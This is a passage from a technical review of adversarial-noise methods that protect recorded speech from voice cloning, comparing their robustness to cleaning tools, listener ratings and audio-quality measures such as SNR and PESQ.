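Training on clean and protected speakers together helped the trainer slightly in Liu and colleagues' test of SpeechShield. Adding four clean speakers lowered the protected speaker's WER from 95.2% to 81.8% and raised SIM from 0.13 to 0.24. The model reproduced the clean speakers' voices well, with SIMs above 0.8.

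They also combined cleaned recordings of the protected speaker with unprotected recordings of other people of the same gender, and labelled them all as one person. WER stayed above 70%, and SIM was around 0.15 for both the protected speaker and the others. A model that learns several voices under one name may blend them into a voice that resembles none of them, so the low similarity isn't strong evidence that the protection worked.

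### Can a published recording keep up?

A defender has to choose a perturbation before uploading the recording, but a trainer can keep the file and wait for a better cleaning tool. For example, SafeSpeech's developers tested it against AudioPure, a 2023 cleaning tool. PhonePuRe appeared in the same year as SafeSpeech and, in Liu and colleagues' experiments, recovered more of both the words and the voice. Recordings posted before PhonePuRe appeared still carry the older protection.

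Liu and colleagues acknowledge that new models and attacks may weaken existing defences, including their own SpeechShield, which they plan to keep improving. Those improvements would help only with new uploads. Fan and colleagues warn that protective perturbations may give people "a false sense of security".

A defender could try to prepare for a cleaning tool by including it in the calculation of the perturbation. Fan and colleagues tried this with AttackVC, giving the defender full access to PhonePuRe, but the verification system still accepted more than 80% of the clones. This doesn't rule out such a defence, because they tested only one cloning model and had to approximate the gradients through PhonePuRe, which take too much memory to calculate exactly. But a real defender would be worse off, since they can't include cleaning tools that don't exist yet.

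The best evidence for the defenders comes from Jin and colleagues, who had no protection method of their own in the comparison. They cleaned SafeSpeech-protected reference clips with DEMUCS and gave them to zero-shot models. The cloned speech improved only slightly for some models and mostly remained worse than with clean clips, so they judged simple denoising "generally insufficient" to get around the protection. However, they used only one general-purpose denoiser and didn't fine-tune on the cleaned audio.

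Recent results from related problems are similarly mixed. *Silence-the-Mimic* (2026), which protects against voice conversion, found that standard cleaning weakened its noise but didn't reliably remove it. *SceneGuard* reports that its audible background noise kept its effect after five treatments, including denoising and MP3 compression. In *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (2026), which concerns hiding a speaker's identity, only one cleaning tool almost completely removed the protection, and only up to a certain noise level. That tool uses a diffusion model, which takes a lot of computation to train and run. A protection that eventually fails can therefore still increase the computation needed for cloning, which may be enough to put off someone who is copying many voices and doesn't care much whose they are.

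## Can the recordings still be used by people?

People can usually understand a protected recording and recognise the speaker, but they can hear that it sounds worse. Zhang and colleagues describe SafeSpeech's perturbations as "imperceptible", but their own listening test doesn't support that.

### What listeners noticed

In the SafeSpeech test, 80 people gave protected recordings an average of 3.19 out of 5 for naturalness. Zhang and colleagues treat any score above 3 as fairly high quality, but in their rating instructions, a 3 meant average quality, "with noise and delays but understandable". The same people gave unprotected recordings 4.76 for quality. Naturalness and quality are different questions, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but inaudible noise should not produce such a large gap.

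The protected recordings preserved the speaker's identity much better. Participants compared them with the originals and said the voice was the same in 98.3% of answers (apparently 236 of 240).

Thirty-six people gave three clips protected with E2E-VGuard an average rating of 3.52, compared with 4.79 for real recordings. Zhang and colleagues explain in an appendix that by "imperceptible" they mean "harmless". The words should stay the same and the recording should remain usable, even if listeners can tell it from the original. That is a reasonable aim for a video's soundtrack, but a weaker claim than "imperceptible" normally implies.

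It also leaves out people who depend on software to follow speech. If E2E-VGuard's noise makes a video site's speech recogniser mistranscribe the audio, a deaf viewer will get wrong captions.

### How loud is SafeSpeech's noise?

SafeSpeech's signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) was 16 to 18 dB in its developers' first measurements but only 7.6 dB in the later E2E-VGuard experiments, so the noise had roughly 7 to 10 times as much power relative to the speech. Both sets of experiments used LibriTTS speech and a noise limit of 8/255. In the later experiments, Zhang and colleagues also measured a PESQ of 1.41, close to the bottom of that scale.

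A difference in sampling rate probably explains little of this. The LibriTTS recordings have 24,000 samples per second, and the CMU ARCTIC ones have 16,000. Suppose someone converted the LibriTTS recordings to the lower rate before measuring SNR. The conversion would remove everything above 8,000 Hz, which is a third of the original frequency range. If the noise were spread evenly, SNR would rise by

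$$10\log_{10}(3/2) \approx 1.8 \text{ dB},$$

which is far less than the gap of 8 to 10 dB. A general difference in how the group measured SNR also seems unlikely, because its two figures for POP's fixed patch, 17.9 and 18.4 dB, nearly agree.

The noise itself may have been different. If the perturbation changes every sample by the full 8/255, speech with an average amplitude of 0.075 has an SNR of 7.6 dB. An SNR of 16 dB for the same speech would require an average perturbation of only 38% of that limit. The update rule printed in both papers would push nearly every sample to the limit, so the later experiment may have used it exactly as printed to generate SafeSpeech's noise. But E2E-VGuard's own noise can't have come from that rule, since its SNR changed when the developers removed the masking terms. The published settings don't show whether the noise differed, and a difference in the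 level of the recordings could also explain the different SNRs.

### What quieter noise costs

A defender can make the noise quieter by lowering $\epsilon$. These are Zhang and colleagues' results for BERT-VITS2 fine-tuned on the single LibriTTS speaker, given as WER in per cent and SIM:

| Limit $\epsilon$ | SafeSpeech | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 76.1 / 0.302 | 34.6 / 0.584 |
| 8/255 | 99.6 / 0.204 | 27.7 / 0.472 |
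| 16/255 | 105.4 / 0.093 | 43.1 / 0.433 |

At 4/255, the model still gets three-quarters of the words wrong, although the voice counts as cloned. At 16/255, none of the test sentences pass the similarity threshold, but SNR would fall to about 10 to 12 dB even by the developers' more favourable measurements. The developers didn't report listener ratings for the quietest and loudest settings, so it isn't clear how much more pleasant the recordings are at 4/255.

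The perceptual terms are another way to improve the sound, and Liu and colleagues tested SafeSpeech with and without them on five models. On LibriTTS, the terms lowered the average WER from 89.0% to 80.0% and raised the average SIM from 0.15 to 0.24. Most of the damage to StyleTTS2 disappeared, with its WER falling from 55.2% to 25.8%, only slightly above the 23.6% with random noise, and its SIM rising from 0.13 to 0.37. BERT-VITS2 still got nearly every word wrong, but its SIM rose from 0.18 to 0.29, which counts as a successful clone. On CMU ARCTIC, the terms weakened the protection less, with average WER falling from 68.7% to 65.5% and SIM staying at 0.24.

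The developers measured a gain of only 1.8 dB from the perceptual terms, which is a poor trade for someone whose voice might be cloned with StyleTTS2.

### Hiding noise behind the voice

Psychoacoustic models estimate how well a loud sound masks quieter ones at nearby frequencies. For each frequency, they give a threshold below which the loud sound should hide an added one. A loud sound can also hide a quiet one just before or after it, but E2E-VGuard uses only masking across frequencies.

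Zhang and colleagues treat the original speech as the masking sound and penalise any noise that rises above its threshold:

$$L_{psy} = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{f=1}^{F}\max\big(0,\ p_{x'-x}(f) - \theta_x(f)\big)$$

Here $F$ is the number of frequencies, $p_{x'-x}(f)$ is the level of the perturbation at frequency $f$ and $\theta_x(f)$ is the threshold set by the speech. If the threshold at one frequency is 40 dB, noise at 46 dB adds 6 to the sum and noise at 35 dB adds nothing. The optimisation can therefore put noise under the loud parts of the voice without increasing the sum, though a separate term penalises the perturbation's overall size.

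The two terms improve the sound but weaken the protection. Removing both lowered SNR from 18.5 to 12.9 dB and PESQ from 1.95 to 1.54, but it also raised the WER of GPT-SoVITS from 66.5% to 90.4% and lowered SIM from 0.123 to 0.081.

This formula does not guarantee that the noise stays below the threshold. The penalty is weighed against the terms that change the voice and mislead the recogniser, so the optimiser can leave some audible noise if that strengthens those effects. The listeners' score of 3.52 suggests that it left audible noise in the recordings.

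### Why SNR and PESQ can disagree

For E2E-VGuard, Zhang and colleagues measured recordings protected with several methods. Higher is better for both scores:

| Method | SNR (dB) | PESQ |
|---|---|---|
| E2E-VGuard, targeted | 20.5 | 2.32 |
| E2E-VGuard, untargeted | 18.5 | 1.95 |
| POP, fixed patch | 18.4 | 3.32 |
| AntiFake | 12.8 | 1.76 |
| POP, whole recording | 11.2 | 1.67 |
| SafeSpeech | 7.6 | 1.41 |
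| AttackVC | −2.5 | 3.89 |

AttackVC has the worst SNR and the best PESQ. SNR treats any difference between the two waveforms as noise, whether or not people can hear it. If someone flips a recording upside down, so that every sample $x$ becomes $-x$, it sounds the same. But the difference between the two waveforms is $2x$, which has four times the power of the speech, and the SNR is

$$10\log_{10}(1/4) \approx -6 \text{ dB}.$$

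AttackVC doesn't add its perturbation directly to the waveform, so software has to rebuild the waveform afterwards. The new waveform can sound similar to the original without lining up with it sample by sample. Two equally loud but completely unaligned waveforms give an SNR of about −3 dB, which is close to AttackVC's score. PESQ compares estimates of how loud each recording sounds at different times and frequencies, so this misalignment has little effect on its score.

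POP's fixed patch and untargeted E2E-VGuard have nearly the same SNR but very different PESQ scores. POP leaves most of each recording untouched, while E2E-VGuard adds noise throughout. SNR doesn't reflect this difference because it adds up the noise energy regardless of where it falls.

PESQ is also an imperfect guide, so listener ratings are better evidence where they exist. Engineers designed PESQ to assess telephone networks and audio compression, not noise shaped by an optimiser. E2E-VGuard's untargeted recordings scored near the bottom of its range, although listeners found them fairly good.

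### Newer methods

*Silence-the-Mimic* (October 2026) replaces the masking penalty with a hard limit. After every optimisation step, it cuts back any change to the spectrogram that exceeds what the masking model allows. The optimiser therefore can't trade sound quality for protection, and there is no penalty weight to tune. The strictest version would leave every audible part of the spectrogram unchanged. The experiments used a looser version that also allows small changes to those parts, so some of the noise may be audible despite the word "imperceptible" in the title.

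On an A100, a data-centre graphics card, the method took 1.0 to 4.0 seconds per recording, and the altered recordings had a PESQ (a speech-quality score where higher is better) between 2.36 and 2.86. With GPT-SoVITS it took 1.0 second, compared with 38 for AntiFake at its standard setting. In a test on the commercial service ElevenLabs, speaker-verification software rejected 71.5% of the clones made from the method's recordings and 81.8% of those made from AntiFake's, but the method's recordings had a PESQ of 2.47, compared with 1.22 for AntiFake's. These quality ratings came from software, not listeners. The experiments used the altered recordings only as reference clips, not as training data, so they didn't test whether the noise would spoil fine-tuning.

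*FreeTalk* (Pu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) is also meant mainly to prevent cloning from short clips. It adds noise that shifts the voice features a speaker-verification model extracts. The noise is limited to a chosen frequency band and to places where the speech already has substantial energy. Speech recognition is supposed to keep working, so that people can still use a voice assistant or translator, whereas E2E-VGuard is designed to disrupt recognition. FreeTalk can also generate one noise pattern per speaker and reuse it on recordings of any length. Because it targets a speaker-verification model rather than the training of a TTS model, it may not prevent fine-tuning.

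Liu and colleagues tested SpeechShield, presented at the DSN conference in 2026, by fine-tuning five TTS models on its altered recordings. Its weakness is how the protected audio sounds. Software that predicts naturalness scored the audio 2.12 at the default setting and 2.52 at the gentlest one, compared with 3.23 for random noise. Liu and colleagues did not recruit listeners to check these predictions.

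Recordings protected by SpeechShield may be less noisy than their SNR of about −2.5 dB suggests. The method compresses a recording into latent values, changes them, and rebuilds the waveform, so some of the measured "noise" could be harmless misalignment with the original, as with AttackVC. Liu and colleagues argue that their encoder preserves the alignment, in which case the noise would be as loud as the SNR suggests. Measuring the SNR of a recording passed through the encoder and decoder without any perturbation would show which explanation is right.

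### Background noise that fits the scene

*SceneGuard* gives up on hiding the noise. Software identifies the setting of a recording, such as a park or an airport, and picks a real background sound from the same kind of place. The protected recording is

$$x'(t) = x(t) + \gamma\, m(t)\, n(t),$$

where $n(t)$ is the background sound, $\gamma$ sets its overall loudness and $m(t)$, between 0 and 1, turns it up or down from moment to moment. The optimiser adjusts $\gamma$ and $m(t)$ to make the speaker's voice features less like the original, while keeping SNR between 10 and 20 dB. SafeSpeech's supposedly imperceptible noise falls within the same range by its developers' own measurements.

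The noise left the words clear, with a WER of 3.6%. PESQ was 2.03, slightly better than untargeted E2E-VGuard's score. In a video filmed on a street, listeners may also mind traffic noise less than hiss, although the developers didn't test this with people.

The evidence for protection is very thin. *SceneGuard* reports a 5.5% fall in speaker similarity, from 1.000 to 0.945, but the first figure compares the original recordings with themselves and the second compares them with the protected versions. The developers did not train a full TTS model because they lacked the computing power. Random noise lowered the same score to 0.965, so most of the fall doesn't depend on choosing a fitting scene. SafeSpeech's protected recordings scored 0.859 on a similar comparison, and listeners still recognised the speaker almost every time. *SceneGuard*'s very small *p*-value means the fall is unlikely to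 be due to chance, but it doesn't measure whether the fall is large enough to prevent cloning.

The developers also tested cloning from a reference clip. Average similarity fell from 0.618 with clean clips to 0.588 with poisoned ones, and the share of successful clones fell from 20.0% to 13.3%. Those percentages would fit 3 and 2 successes out of 15, which would be a difference of one clip. Most attempts failed even with clean clips because the test counted a clone as successful only if its similarity was above 0.7.

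### Live speech and old recordings

Even on a fast gaming graphics card, E2E-VGuard takes 98 seconds to protect one recording. At that rate, it would need more than three and a half hours to protect SafeSpeech's 134 LibriTTS clips, which contain only about ten minutes of speech.

To protect live talks, Zhang and colleagues played SafeSpeech's noise into the room. A laptop recorded about five seconds of a volunteer's speech and sent it to a computer with an A800 card. The computer generated the noise, which the laptop played continuously through a loudspeaker while a phone 50 cm away recorded the speech. With the noise at 50 dBA, none of three zero-shot models cloned the voice successfully. At 40 dBA, one did. The room's background level was 22 dBA, so anyone present would have heard the noise clearly.

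The noise started about 14 seconds after the system began recording. Jin and colleagues found that zero-shot cloning gains little from clips longer than 8 to 12 seconds, so someone who records the opening of the talk may already have all the clean speech they need. The speaker could avoid this by generating the noise beforehand from an older recording.

SpeechShield is better suited to a livestream, because it alters the audio before sending it out. Liu and colleagues first learn a general perturbation for the speaker, then adapt it to each new clip in a few steps. For clips averaging 3.4 seconds, this took 1.9 seconds on an A800, compared with 21.9 seconds for SafeSpeech. Each clip must finish before the software can process it, so viewers would hear the speech about five seconds late. With a 0.9-second clip and weaker protection, the total delay would be about 1.6 seconds, which is fine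 for a broadcast but awkward in a conversation.

No method can protect speech that someone else has already recorded. A speaker who protects every new upload is still exposed through unprotected recordings that friends, employers or event organisers have published.
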